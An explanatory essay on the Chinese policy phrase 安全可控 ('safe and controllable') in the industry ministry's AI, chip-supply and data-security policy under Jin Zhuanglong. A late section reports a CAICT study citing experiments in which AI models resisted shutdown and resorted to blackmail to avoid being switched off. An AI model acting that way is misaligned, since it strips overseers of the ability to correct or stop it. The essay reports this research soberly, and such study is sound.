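# "Safe and controllable" (安全可控) in Chinese industry-ministry AI policy under Jin Zhuanglong

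## What the phrase means, and who Jin Zhuanglong is

安全可控 (*anquan kekong*) is a phrase in Chinese government policy that translators translate as "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable". Officials apply it to microchips, telecoms networks, industrial data and AI systems, with slightly different meanings. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which promotes and regulates China's manufacturing and telecoms, is one of the bodies that use it. Jin Zhuanglong (金壮龙) headed the ministry from 2022 to 2025.

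The phrase appeared in a national law seven years before Jin took over the ministry, so he did not coin it. Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, was still using it more than a year after Jin left. A sentence containing 安全可控 may come from Jin, from a document his ministry issued, or from Xi or another part of the state, and these sources are not equally good evidence of what Jin thought.

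### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety", which in English is mostly about accidents, and "security", which is mostly about adversaries. For example, the contents page of MIIT's *全民国家安全教育法治宣传手册* (2022), a handbook of security statutes for public education, lists the 国家安全法, the 核安全法 and the 生物安全法. Their usual English names are the National Security Law, the Nuclear Safety Law and the Biosecurity Law.

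Chinese legal definitions do not force a choice between "safety" and "security" either. Article 2 of the National Security Law, as translated in DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), defines national security as a situation in which the state's major interests are not in danger or under internal or external threat, together with the capacity to maintain that situation. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国数据安全法* (2021), the Data Security Law, similarly defines data security as the effective protection and lawful use of data, together with the ability to sustain that condition. Neither definition depends on whether the source of harm is deliberate or accidental.

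The other half of the phrase, 可控, means "can be controlled". It has no grammatical subject, so readers must infer from context who controls what. For chip supply, the controller is China rather than a foreign vendor. For a telecoms network, it is the operator and the authorities, and for an AI model, it may be human beings in general. The character 控 also appears in 失控, "loss of control", a term familiar from debates about advanced AI. This is one reason foreign readers can mistake 可控 for a statement about AI risk when the subject is procurement.

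The translation can shift considerably, as it does in Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the English account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable" and, some paragraphs later, "safe, secure and controllable". In the Chinese text, which a provincial foreign affairs office published alongside the English as Xi (2026), *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, the shorter phrase is 安全可控 and the longer one is 安全、可靠、可控, literally "safe, reliable, controllable". Both contain 安全, and the word Xi added is 可靠, "reliable", which has no obvious counterpart in the English. An English reader would instead conclude that Xi started with security and then added safety.

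The translator probably split 安全 into "safe" and "secure" and dropped "reliable" (可靠), since earlier in the same sentence a single 安全 becomes "safety and security". The translator may instead have meant "secure" to stand for 可靠. Elsewhere in the speech 安全 is translated simply as "security". In the paragraph that begins with 安全可控, the word shifts from the behaviour of machines to rivalry between states, as Xi first asks that AI stay under human control and then objects to countries that stretch the concept of national security (国家安全) too far.

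The choice of "safe" or "secure" in an official English text is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese official meant. The Chinese wording is better evidence, and the noun the phrase describes is usually better still.

### Four formulas that look alike

Chinese documents contain several close relatives of 安全可控, built from the same few words.

| Formula | Word for word | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
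| 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*) | safe or secure, controllable | Technology, infrastructure, data, AI |
| 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*) | independent, controllable | Technology and supply chains that foreigners cannot cut off |
| 安全可靠 (*anquan kekao*) | safe or secure, reliable | Supply chains, often next to 自主可控; also new technologies |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | safe, reliable, controllable | AI systems |

The most important distinction is between 安全可控 and 自主可控. 自主 means acting independently, so calling a technology 自主可控 is a claim about where it comes from and who could withhold it. 安全可控 is a looser term. In principle, a foreign-made router could be 安全可控 if Chinese inspectors had examined it and its operator had secured it, but it would not be 自主可控, because the manufacturer could stop selling it. A Chinese router full of security holes would be 自主可控 but not 安全可控.

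Chinese regulators have relied on that distinction when dealing with foreign business. When the Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017, the Cyberspace Administration of China insisted that the law did not keep foreign companies or their products out of the market, according to Xinhua's *Cyber security law boosts free flow of information, not a trade barrier* (2017). The statement shows that the official position did not equate "secure" with "Chinese", though the regulator was defending its own law and officials may have behaved differently in practice.

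安全可靠 appears most often in discussions of supply chains, where officials tend to pair it with 自主可控, but it is also used elsewhere. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全*, has a section heading about keeping "emerging fields" (新兴领域) 安全可靠.

The three-part version, 安全、可靠、可控, has the clearest link to AI because Xi applied it to artificial intelligence itself in his Shanghai speech. The date and occasion of that speech are firmly established, but it was probably not the first use of the phrase.

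### The 2015 law and the three meanings

Article 25 of the National Security Law, which the national legislature's Standing Committee passed on 1 July 2015, directs the state to achieve the "security and controllability" (安全可控) of core network and information technologies, critical infrastructure, and information systems and data in important areas. Article 24 uses a related phrase, 自主可控, which DigiChina, a Stanford-based translation project, translates as "indigenous, controllable." It commits the state to faster development of technologies that fit this description, including the core technologies of important sectors.

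The legislators put 自主可控 in the article on developing technology and 安全可控 in the article on protecting networks and information, which suggests that they did not regard the two as synonyms. But Article 25 contains no test for when a technology is 安全可控 and no statement of who must control it. The closest the law comes to a mechanism is Article 59, which provides for national security reviews of foreign investment, particular goods and core technologies, and information technology products and services. Article 59 does not contain the phrase, so officials have had considerable room to decide what it means.

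The wording seems not to have changed since the law was adopted in 2015. JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家安全法* (2026), a Japanese translation by Japan's trade promotion agency, last updated in March 2026, records the 2015 adoption and no later amendment.

安全可控 can have three distinct meanings. At a hypothetical steelworks where an AI system runs the furnace, the first concerns supply, or whether the plant could keep running and replacing the system if a foreign government banned the sale of the chips inside it. The second concerns networks and data, or whether an intruder could break into the plant's network or steal its production records. The third concerns the system's behaviour, or whether it sets the right temperature and staff can overrule it when it does not.

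A system can be safe and controllable in one of these senses and not in another. A furnace controller built from Chinese parts and sealed off from the internet may still be bad at its job, while a superb one may run on chips that the plant can never buy again. Articles 24 and 25 provide a clear basis for the supply meaning and for the network and data meaning. They provide no explicit basis for the behaviour meaning, since neither article mentions AI or addresses whether a machine does what its operators intend. The basis for that meaning is in later documents, such as Xi's speech.

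### What the ministry does

MIIT is primarily an industrial ministry. In a notice about a leadership study session on 17 November, MIIT (2026) described its work as developing advanced manufacturing, speeding up "new industrialization" (新型工业化, the Party's programme for upgrading industry through technology), and making China a "manufacturing power" and a "cyber power". Its reach is wide, and MIIT (2026) listed officials at a disciplinary meeting on 27 November from bodies including the national defence industry administration, the state tobacco monopoly, the ministry's universities and the telecoms regulators of every province.

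The job also covers small firms. MIIT's *全国中小企业工作座谈会在济南召开* (2026), on a conference in Jinan in early December, reported 2,345 new "little giants", the official label for specialised smaller companies selected for state support. At a parallel event in the city, organisers launched a nationwide tour to bring AI to small and medium-sized businesses.

MIIT's *全国信息通信监管工作座谈会在合肥召开* (2026) describes a meeting of telecoms regulators in Hefei on 26 November 2026, which vice-minister Yu Xiaohui addressed. The agenda included 6G, optical communications, phone and online fraud, cyber defence and the supervision of data security. The ministry called AI a "key technological variable" for the industry. The notice again uses 安全 in two senses. The ministry wants networks with "intrinsic 安全" (本质安全), an expression Chinese engineers use for equipment designed not to fail dangerously, and stronger "network 安全",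 the ordinary term for cybersecurity.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which Xinhua calls the country's internet regulator, plans and coordinates cybersecurity work across the government under the 2016 text of the Cybersecurity Law (*中华人民共和国网络安全法*), while the telecoms regulator (MIIT), the police and other agencies act within their own remits. The Data Security Law divides responsibility similarly. Article 6 makes the authorities for industry, telecoms, transport, finance, health and several other fields responsible for data security in their own sectors, and covers the cyberspace authority separately. MIIT is therefore the sector regulator for a car factory's production data.

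The two bodies share some goals. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. A new Article 3, as translated in JETRO's *中華人民共和国サイバーセキュリティ法* (2026), calls for Party leadership of cybersecurity work, for planning development and security together, and for building the "cyber power" that MIIT also names as its aim. MIIT differs in that it has to make industries grow as well as regulate them. When its officials write 安全可控, they usually have in mind a product, production line or network that they also want more of.

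### Jin's career and his successors

Jin, born in 1964, is an aerospace engineer. He studied winged-missile design at Beihang University in Beijing, joined the Shanghai Aerospace Bureau in 1989 and was running it by 1998. He later held senior posts at the state space conglomerate and in the commission that then oversaw the defence industry. In 2008 he became general manager of the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China (COMAC), the state-owned airliner maker, and in 2012 its chairman. From 2017 he was executive deputy director of the office that served the Party's commission on military-civilian integration, the policy of sharing technology between the armed forces and civilian industry. He took over MIIT in July 2022. The Party replaced him as the ministry's Party secretary on 28 February 2025, and he ceased to be minister on 30 April. On 29 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee approved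 a disciplinary report on his "serious violations of discipline and law" and confirmed the Politburo's earlier decision to expel him from the Party, as Sina Tech reported in *工信部原党组书记、部长金壮龙被开除党籍处分* (2026).

The official announcement gave no details of the case and did not link it to AI policy. The next day, the ministry's leadership declared its firm support for the expulsion in a notice that ifeng carried as *工业和信息化部传达学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神* (2026).

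Li Lecheng (李乐成), until then governor of Liaoning province, succeeded Jin as the ministry's Party secretary in February 2025 and as minister in April, according to ifeng's *李乐成任安徽省委书记（图/简历）* (2026). In March and April 2025, therefore, Jin was still minister in name while Li led the ministry's Party group, so a document from those weeks is hard to attribute to either man.

Li's term as minister was short. The Party made him its chief in Anhui province on 23 September 2026, as Xinhua reported in *CPC Central Committee appoints Party chiefs for provinces of Anhui, Henan, Fujian* (2026), and the legislature formally ended his term on 6 November, according to Quanzhou Net's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会决定免职的名单* (2026). The post has been vacant since. Ke Jixin (柯吉欣), a vice-minister, briefed the ministry's staff on the Central Committee's decisions at the end of October and chaired the disciplinary meeting in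 November. MIIT still gave his title as vice-minister on 2 December.

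## Controllable supply: independence from foreign technology

In the supply sense, a technology is controllable if no foreign supplier or government can cut it off, alter it or exploit it. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, by barring American companies from selling to it, because ZTE had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations. A supplier can alter a product by sending out an update that the owner cannot inspect or refuse, and can exploit it by using it to collect the owner's data, perhaps on the orders of an intelligence agency.

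自主可控 ("independently controllable") is the usual term when the worry is losing access to foreign technology, but officials and experts also use 安全可控 in this sense. In October 2024, China Electronics News (2024), a newspaper that MIIT supervises, interviewed Yang Xudong, the head of a national electronics standards institute. Yang called solar power one of the few Chinese industries to have achieved "end-to-end" 安全可控. Since he mentioned this alongside the industry's lead over foreign competitors, he almost certainly meant that China can carry out every stage of production itself.

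### The 2014 banking rule

The China Banking Regulatory Commission made the first serious attempt to quantify the phrase in September 2014, when it issued guidance on "secure and controllable" information technology. MIIT co-signed the guidance, eight years before Jin arrived there. It told banks to raise their use of such technology by at least 15% a year from 2015, until it made up at least 75% of the total in 2019. The two targets are consistent if the 15% means percentage points, since five annual increases of 15 points add up to 75.

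A follow-up guideline in December 2014 sorted bank technology into categories and set the conditions each had to meet to count toward the quota. For some products, the conditions included Chinese ownership of the intellectual property and filing the source code (the human-readable text of a program) with the regulator.

The two conditions address different risks. Filing source code offers some protection against alteration and exploitation, because an inspector who reads the code may find a back door. It offers none against a supply cut-off, which Chinese ownership of the intellectual property helps guard against. A foreign vendor could in principle meet the first condition by handing over its code, but it would still fail the second because its intellectual property would not be Chinese.

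In January 2015, American business groups wrote to the Party's cybersecurity leading group, which Xi chaired, to object and ask for a delay. In April the regulators told banks to suspend the guideline while they revised it. Beijing kept the idea, though, and wrote 安全可控 into the National Security Law less than three months later, without setting a percentage.

### The 2018 standard

In 2018, China's standards authorities published GB/T 36630, a national standard for evaluating whether IT products are 安全可控. It has a general part and separate parts on processors, operating systems, office software and general-purpose computers. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is binding only if a law, regulator or buyer requires it.

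Under the standard, a product is 安全可控 if it preserves the user's rights to decide what happens to their data, to control the product, and to choose a different one. This definition is broader than domestic manufacture and does not include nationality.

If a bank's servers used a foreign processor, an evaluator looking at data would want to know whether the chip contains any undocumented function that could read or transmit what passes through it. On control, the evaluator would want to know whether the manufacturer can change the chip's behaviour with an update that the bank has not approved. Choice is harder to assess, because it depends on the bank's situation as well as on the chip. If the bank's software runs only on that family of processors, the bank has to accept it when the manufacturer raises prices or ends support.

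Good documentation could get the foreign chip through the first two questions. It would help much less with the third, and not at all if the manufacturer's government banned the sale. A Chinese processor has the advantage on that question, although one made in a foreign factory or designed with foreign software would have some of the same weakness. So the standard is formally neutral about nationality, but it would be harder for a foreign supplier to satisfy.

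### Jin's use of 自主可控

Jin uses the phrase 自主可控、安全可靠 ("independently controllable, safe and reliable") twice in *Fully Implement the Spirit of the 20th Party Congress*, a long article on new industrialization dated February 2024. He first reports Xi's demand that "key production chains" meet this description. Later, in setting out his ministry's own tasks, he promises under the heading of research on key and core technologies to repair weak points, build on strengths and create industrial and supply chains that meet the same description.

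Even in the second use, Jin was repeating Xi, who had called for supply chains of exactly this kind in an April 2020 speech that the Party journal *Qiushi* later published. Xi added that China should try to have at least one alternative source for every important product and supply channel. That standard falls well short of making everything at home, and a second foreign supplier could meet it if the two suppliers were unlikely to stop selling at the same time.

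Jin's reasons are partly historical. He writes that China missed three industrial revolutions and fell into a "backward and beaten down state", and that AI is leading the next one. He also admits to "conspicuous shortcomings" in core technologies and supply chain security, and accuses the United States of constantly suppressing China's advanced manufacturing.

Jin had made the domestic case for the policy in gentler terms a month earlier. CSIS's *Constructing a Modern Industrial System Centered on Advanced Manufacturing* (2024), a Washington think tank's translation of his January interview with *People's Daily*, has many of the same passages almost word for word. In the article, Jin calls for supply chains that are 自主可控、安全可靠, but the interview has only "resilience and security" and does not include the complaint about the United States. The interview is shorter, so these differences may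 only reflect editing. Even so, a search for the formula alone would miss some of what Jin said about supply.

Jin was more specific in an interview at the end of August, Xinhua's *China to accelerate promotion of new industrialization, says minister* (2024). He said that other countries still controlled some key and core technologies, and he promised "independent and controllable" supply chains in areas such as integrated circuits and medical equipment. Here too he was following the Party. *Take the Central-led Industrial Chain Policy as the Guide* (Jiang, 2024) explains that a Central Committee meeting that July had called urgently for such chains. The Committee's decision named both of Jin's examples.

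One example of the policy is a 300-megawatt gas turbine that engineers in Shanghai fired up for the first time on 7 October 2024, after eight years of work. China Electronics News (2024) described it as the most powerful turbine China had developed on its own, with performance roughly level with mainstream foreign machines of the same class. Jin attended and urged the team to achieve independent development of large turbines soon. He also told them not to compromise on "quality and safety" (质量安全), where 安全 refers to safety from mechanical failure. Jin was evidently comfortable talking about safety in the engineering sense when the subject was turbines.

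Jin's ambitions went beyond independence. In the long article, he wants leading Chinese companies to acquire "control" over production chains (产业链控制力). In November 2024 he urged equipment makers to occupy the world's "commanding heights" and take control of the technical conversation (掌控技术话语权), according to China Electronics News (2024). Such a position makes a company hard to cut off and also lets it cut off others.

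### What Jin said about AI

Jin did not apply 安全可控 to AI in the long article, the January interview or the other statements discussed here. He may have done so in another speech, but it was not one of his themes.

The long article's section on AI is about growth. Jin expects the main use of large language models to be in production, which he calls a new field of "very fierce" international competition. He wants more investment in computing power, algorithms, models and data, along with smart factories and smart supply chains. He comes closest to discussing safety in a paragraph on digital infrastructure, where one sentence covers protecting industrial data and improving "data security" and "application security". He does not discuss models behaving in ways their developers did not intend, or people losing control of them.

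Elsewhere in the article, Jin uses the word "risk" for two threats to Chinese industry. He tells industries in which China leads to watch for disruptive technologies and "identify risk points" so that competitors do not overtake them, and he warns of overcapacity.

On 5 July 2024 a reporter at a government press conference asked Jin what the ministry would do next about emerging industries such as AI and future industries such as humanoid robots. Jin replied that AI was profoundly changing how people live and work, according to the transcript in the MIIT newspaper. He grouped it with hydrogen, new materials, commercial spaceflight and other emerging industries that should use China's large home market to grow and produce leading companies. China Daily's *Firms to get support for future tech, products* (2024) summarises his remarks on future industries, including brain-computer interfaces,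 6G and quantum technology. He promised research projects, "landmark products" and business incubators. The summary does not mention AI risk, though a reporter could easily have left out a passing remark.

His other appearances were similar. China Daily's *【双语财讯】工信部:加快布局前沿领域 全面推进6G技术研发* (2023) covered a March 2023 press conference at which he presented future industries as a way for China to take the lead. He told state television that these industries included uses of AI in industry and healthcare, as Yuan reported for the trade site JW Insights. China Daily's *Integration of digital, real economy creates impetus* (2024) covered his August 2024 *People's Daily* article, in which he argued for merging the digital economy with the "real" one to get more out of China's manufacturing strength.

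He came closest to discussing AI governance in an October 2024 interview with China Electronics News, when he said the ministry would help improve "development policies and governance systems" for strategic industries. The industries he listed included biomedicine and quantum technology as well as AI, and he was answering a question about keeping up investment in manufacturing.

Jin could easily have said more in his October interview, which explained the Central Committee's July 2024 decision. A month earlier, in the same MIIT newspaper, Hu Guodong, a Party official at a research institute under the ministry, had pointed out that the decision called for an AI safety supervision system (人工智能安全监管制度). Hu argued that China urgently needed a system for governing AI safety, and he quoted the central leadership's instruction to keep AI 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable, controllable"), which dates from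 a 2018 Politburo study session.

Jin could have used the vocabulary of AI safety with Xi's authority behind it. His silence is only weak evidence about his private views, since Chinese ministers generally keep to their own portfolios and other agencies had a larger role in regulating AI models, but it is better evidence of how he saw his job. The ministry's priorities for 2025 support the same conclusion. China Electronics News (2024) listed twelve of them after the national work conference in December 2024, and neither AI nor 安全 appears in any of the headings.

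### Chips and core AI technology after Jin

After Jin left, the ministry kept the supply goal and began to apply it more directly to AI. A 2025 MIIT task list set a target for training chips, the processors developers use to build AI models, to reach 90% of advanced international performance by 2027. Unlike the bank quota, which covered how much approved technology customers used, this target concerns how good the chips are. A Chinese chip that met the 90% level in 2025 would later fall below it if foreign chips kept improving.

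In September 2025 vice-minister Zhang Yunming told a press conference that the ministry would speed up work on high-end computing chips and on making hardware and software work together, according to a Huanqiu report on MIIT. Making them work together matters because a domestic chip is of little use to a developer whose programs run only on a foreign one. In the same answer Zhang promised research on the safety of large models (大模型安全) and help for companies in guarding against AI's ethical risks. This goes further than Jin's statements, but the new minister, Li Lecheng, may have had little to do with the change, because the State Council, China's cabinet, had just issued a national "AI+" policy.

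On 7 January 2026, MIIT and seven other departments issued the plan that Zhang announced at that press conference, as opinions on "AI + manufacturing". By 2027, according to Zhitong Finance's *Eight departments*, they want China to have a "safe and reliable supply" of key core AI technologies and three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing. "Safe and reliable", the standard translation of 安全可靠, describes the supply here, so the target concerns whether Chinese industry can get the technology it needs, not how AI systems behave.

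安全可靠 is also looser than 自主可控, and it does not strictly rule out foreign suppliers. In practice the ministry is working towards domestic ones, as is the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency. In July 2026 a commission spokesman announced that a supercluster of 100,000 AI processors had gone into operation. In Webull's English version it is the first "produced nationwide", which is probably a mistranslation of 全国产, "entirely domestically made". If so, China can now build very large AI systems without foreign processors. The announcement does not show how well the cluster performs, or whether the factories that made its chips rely on foreign equipment.

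### The dispute over protectionism

Foreign companies have long suspected that "secure and controllable" is a euphemism for telling Chinese customers to buy Chinese products. Their best evidence is the banking rule, which combined a rising quota with an ownership condition that foreign companies could not meet, and which applied to banks rather than the army or the secret services.

Jin answered such worries by saying that China was open. In March 2023 he promised better services for foreign investors and closer cooperation on supply chains, China Securities Journal (2023) reported. He named integrated circuits and medical equipment among the industries that should coordinate resources globally. Seventeen months later, he wanted "independent and controllable" supply chains for the same two fields. According to China Electronics News (2024), he told Italy's industry minister, Adolfo Urso,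 in July 2024 that China was removing all restrictions on foreign investment in manufacturing, and asked for fair treatment of Chinese companies in Italy.

The two positions are compatible only because Jin's assurance to Urso was about investment, while the objection to the banking rule was about sales. A foreign company may be free to build a factory in China and still lose orders because its customers are under pressure to choose a product that no foreign government can block.

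The stronger Chinese argument is that foreign governments do cut China off. In October 2022, three months after Jin took over the ministry, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and it has tightened the rules since. Chinese companies that relied on the best American processors then faced a risk they could not control. Chinese commentators add that other countries also want technological independence. According to an analysis on a website of China's Ministry of Commerce, many countries increasingly want key technologies to be 自主可控 (independent and controllable), as shown by European demand for "sovereign" cloud computing.

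This defence does not fully fit the dates. The banking rule came nearly four years before the ZTE ban and eight years before the 2022 controls, so neither can have caused it. But Chinese fears had some basis even then. In early 2015, while American companies were protesting against the rule, the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for Chinese supercomputers.

Export controls are a strong reason to replace foreign advanced chips, because the supply has been cut off. They are a much weaker reason to replace foreign medical equipment, since American and European manufacturers are generally eager to sell scanners to Chinese hospitals and their governments mostly let them. In June 2025 the European Commission excluded Chinese companies from EU public contracts for medical devices worth more than €5 million, after finding that Chinese public buyers discriminated against European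 suppliers. It would be too late to start building scanners after a ban, but the same argument would justify replacing almost any import.

China has also shown that it can restrict other countries' supplies. In April 2025 it placed export controls on seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. Carmakers abroad soon ran short, since their supply from China was not 可控 (controllable). Jin's long article lists rare earths among the industries in which China leads and must "consolidate" its advantage.

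## Protected data and reliable AI systems

Of the other two meanings of 安全可控, one concerns networks and data and the other concerns the behaviour of AI systems. While Jin was minister, MIIT wrote detailed, binding rules on protecting data. For AI systems, it mostly planned standards and collected examples, while research institutes linked to the ministry did much of the detailed work on AI risk.

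### Rules for industrial data

MIIT issued data-security measures for industry and telecoms in December 2022, five months after Jin took over, and they took effect on 1 January 2023. The ministry's cybersecurity bureau said at the time that they were meant to turn the general duties in the Data Security Law into specific ones. The measures divide data into three classes by how much harm would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused it.

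| Class | Possible harm | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| General (一般数据) | Small, or affecting few people and companies | Limit who can use the data, keep logs for at least six months, train staff, prepare and rehearse an emergency plan |
| Important (重要数据) | A threat to national security, serious damage to an industry, or a major data incident or industrial accident | All of the above; also file a description of the data with the local regulator, name the managers responsible, use safeguards such as encryption, assess the risks every year, report incidents immediately |
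| Core (核心数据) | A serious threat to national security, major damage to key companies or infrastructure, or widespread shutdowns | All of the above; also obtain a government review, which goes up to MIIT, before passing the data to another organisation |

Companies first classify their own data. At a steelworks, the canteen accounts would be general data, while the process for an alloy that few Chinese plants can make might be important data. If the plant handles both together and cannot protect them separately, the stricter rules apply to all of it. The filing for important and core data describes the data's source, volume, purpose and any transfer abroad, but does not include the data itself. If the volume of one type of important or core data changes by 30% or more, the company has three months to update the filing.

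Regulators can fine a company that breaches these duties, suspend its business or revoke its licence, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. In May 2024, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity*, the ministry added rules for the yearly risk assessment. They require a company with important or core data to examine whether it has a lawful and necessary purpose for using the data, whether its technical protections work, and whether its staff know the law. MIIT has also drafted guidance on penalties to make local regulators' decisions more consistent.

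The 2022 measures do not use the term 安全可控, but they give companies control over access to industrial data and give the state control over some of the ways it can leave China. For example, a company needs MIIT's approval to give industrial data stored in China to a foreign industrial regulator.

The measures have little to do with how AI systems behave. Article 16 requires companies that use data for automated decisions to make those decisions transparent and their results fair and reasonable. It sets no standard of accuracy and gives staff no right to override the system. Industrial accidents affect how data is classified, but only as a possible result of the data being compromised. If a furnace model overheated the steel because its developers had trained it badly, using data that nobody had stolen or altered, the plant would probably not have broken these rules.

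### The 2024 data-security plan

In February 2024 MIIT followed the measures with a three-year plan for manufacturing and other industry, the *工业领域数据安全能力提升实施方案（2024-2026年）* (2024). The plan aimed for more than 45,000 companies to classify their data and protect it accordingly by the end of 2026, including at least the top 10% of larger industrial companies in each province, ranked by revenue within their industry. Other targets were at least 100 standards, 200 model cases from ten or more industries, 30,000 training places and more than 5,000 specialists.

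Nearly all of these numbers measure activity, so a company could classify its data, count towards the 45,000 and still suffer a serious leak. The plan also sets a goal for results, the effective prevention of major risks, but attaches no number to it. Counting basic steps was still a reasonable way to start, since industrial companies were generally weak at data security and local regulators lacked staff and tools, as MIIT admitted in its explanation of the plan.

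In the plan, MIIT also told officials to draw up a list of companies for closer supervision, choosing those that had mastered key and core technologies or that mattered to supply-chain security. Regulators are therefore more likely to supervise data security at companies that help China do without foreign technology.

The plan lists ransomware, back doors and "uncontrolled remote maintenance" (非受控远程运维) among common dangers. The last is the plan's closest wording to 可控, and it overlaps with the worry about foreign suppliers, because a technician who can repair a machine from abroad may also be able to copy its data or switch it off. BusinessLIVE's *China to enter stealth mode to protect key industries* (2024) reported the plan alongside news that Chinese state bodies were replacing Western hardware and software, partly for fear of hacking. The plan itself does not require the replacement of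 foreign equipment. A factory could meet its requirements with German machines if it controlled who could log in to them.

### Robots, standards and industrial AI

MIIT's guidance on humanoid robots, dated 20 October 2023 and published two weeks later, mainly aimed to build up an industry. The ministry wanted mass production by 2025 and a "safe and effective supply of core components", according to the South China Morning Post's *China says humanoid robots are new engine of growth*. By 2027 it wanted a "safe, reliable" supply chain, according to Akin's *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023). A Chinese broker's summary gives the original terms as 安全有效 and 安全可靠. As in the later "AI + manufacturing" plan, both terms describe supply.

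The discussion also touched on the robots' own safety. Cui and Chen's article on the guidance, *Humanoid Robot R&D to Drive Advanced Tech* (2023), mentions highly reliable, safe and stable robots. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* notes that one of the goals for 2025 was to explore "effective governance mechanisms". This was a modest aim compared with mass production. By March 2026 China had a standards system for humanoid robots, but an interviewee in China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will better regulate their use* (2026) still described safety standards as the most pressing need.

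In 2024 MIIT, the cyberspace regulator, the planning agency and the national standards body jointly issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, a programme for writing AI standards. The guidelines aimed for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026 and for China to help write at least 20 international ones. Safety governance (安全治理) was one of seven areas, which also included computing power and industrial uses. Dong Jian, one of the main drafters, told state television that safety standards could set technical "red lines".

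The guidelines are a programme for writing standards, so they do not themselves set how reliable a company's model must be. They also use 安全 in more than one sense. The opening of the Chinese text, MIIT's *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), says that standards should help to safeguard "industrial security" (产业安全), which refers to the condition of China's AI industry, not to what its products do.

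MIIT dealt with safety testing more directly in a notice dated 29 July 2024, which invited companies and research institutes to submit examples of AI in industry during August. One of the notice's four categories covered supporting services and included three kinds of "safety" tool, for testing AI systems, evaluating how far people can trust them, and checking the content they produce.

安全可控 does not appear in the notice or its application form. Entering was voluntary, and the reward was publicity. Companies could submit safety-testing products, but entries did not have to have undergone safety testing. A steelworks could enter its AI furnace controller by describing how advanced and profitable it was, without reporting how often it failed or whether staff could override it. However, applicants that used a large model were asked on the form for its country of origin, and all applicants had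 to own the intellectual property in what they submitted.

### Everything under one word

Hu Guodong, the Party official at the ministry's research institute CCID who called for an AI safety system in September 2024, thought such a system should cover much more. In his article, he divided AI safety into four layers.

Hu began with hardware, where he wanted engineers to check chips for malicious circuits and back doors. For models, he wanted developers to review training data, audit performance and align outputs with ethical norms. For programming tools, he recommended Chinese operating systems and software frameworks to reduce dependence on foreign technology. In applications such as power grids and factories, he wanted encryption, intrusion detection and a way for people to take over in time. He also said the system should protect four kinds of security: sovereignty, industrial supply chains,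 ideology, and energy and resources. Ideological security meant ensuring that AI-generated content meets the state's requirements.

Hu had some reason to treat these concerns together, because they overlap. An attacker who poisons a model's training data commits a cyberattack and makes the model unreliable, and a back door in an imported chip could affect supply, data and behaviour at once. Many of the dangers he cited, from prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) to giving AI systems too much freedom to act, involve both security and safety.

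When 安全 covers everything, progress on one part can be mistaken for progress on another. For example, replacing an American operating system does nothing to stop a model from generating false information. Hu called for a governance system that was itself 自主可控 ("independently controllable") and did not use the term 安全可控. He also did not say which of his many tasks should come first.

### What CAICT worries about

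The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another research body linked to MIIT, has done more to separate these risks. In December 2024, while Jin was still minister, it published *人工智能风险治理报告*, a guide to managing AI risk for companies. The guide distinguishes "built-in" problems (内生安全) in the data, model, software or hardware, such as poisoned training data and decisions that nobody can explain, from "derived" ones (衍生安全) that arise when people use the system, such as fraud, job losses and help with making weapons.

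CAICT advised companies to rank risks by comparing their severity with what people would accept. Risks whose severity far exceeds the acceptable level are high priority and should get a dedicated team and budget. If the company cannot reduce such a risk soon, it should consider delaying or cancelling the system. The advice is sensible but leaves the company to decide what is acceptable. CAICT said the aim of checking for technical risks was to keep AI systems 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable, controllable"), the same formula Hu quoted.

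CAICT, a Chinese research body that advises industry, was much more concerned about loss of control in its next report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*. The report was published in January 2026, nine months after Jin left office. It cited an experiment by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 trials despite being told to allow it. It also cited tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time to avoid being switched off. Researchers had built these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are not estimates of how often it happens in ordinary use.

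In its own tests of more everyday failures, CAICT found that language models invented or distorted information in over 10% of their outputs, and that models which also handle images or sound did so in over 30%. CAICT did not name the models alongside these figures, so the figures are hard to compare with other results.

Its main test is the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT launched with an industry alliance in April 2024. The first version had more than 500,000 test inputs, mostly about forbidden content, information leaks and social ethics, along with over 80 templates for tricking a model into breaking its rules. By the 2026 report, the collection had passed a million items, and CAICT had extended the framework to applications, protective measures and "frontier" risks. But CAICT acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on a standard set of safety tests.

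The 2026 report also uses 安全可控 in three different ways:

- For the behaviour of models. It introduces a passage on invented facts, bias and resistance to shutdown, as the quality that more capable models put at risk.
- For content. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, filters what its AI assistant tells customers so that the output is more 安全可控.
- For technology that banks buy from outside suppliers. Most banks run such models on their own premises, to protect data and privacy.

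A system can protect data without behaving reliably. A bank that runs a model on its own servers has better control over its customers' records, but it still may not know what data the supplier used to train the model or why the model gives a particular answer. Elsewhere in the report, CAICT warned that companies using someone else's model can add filters and reference material but cannot effectively prevent flaws inside the model.

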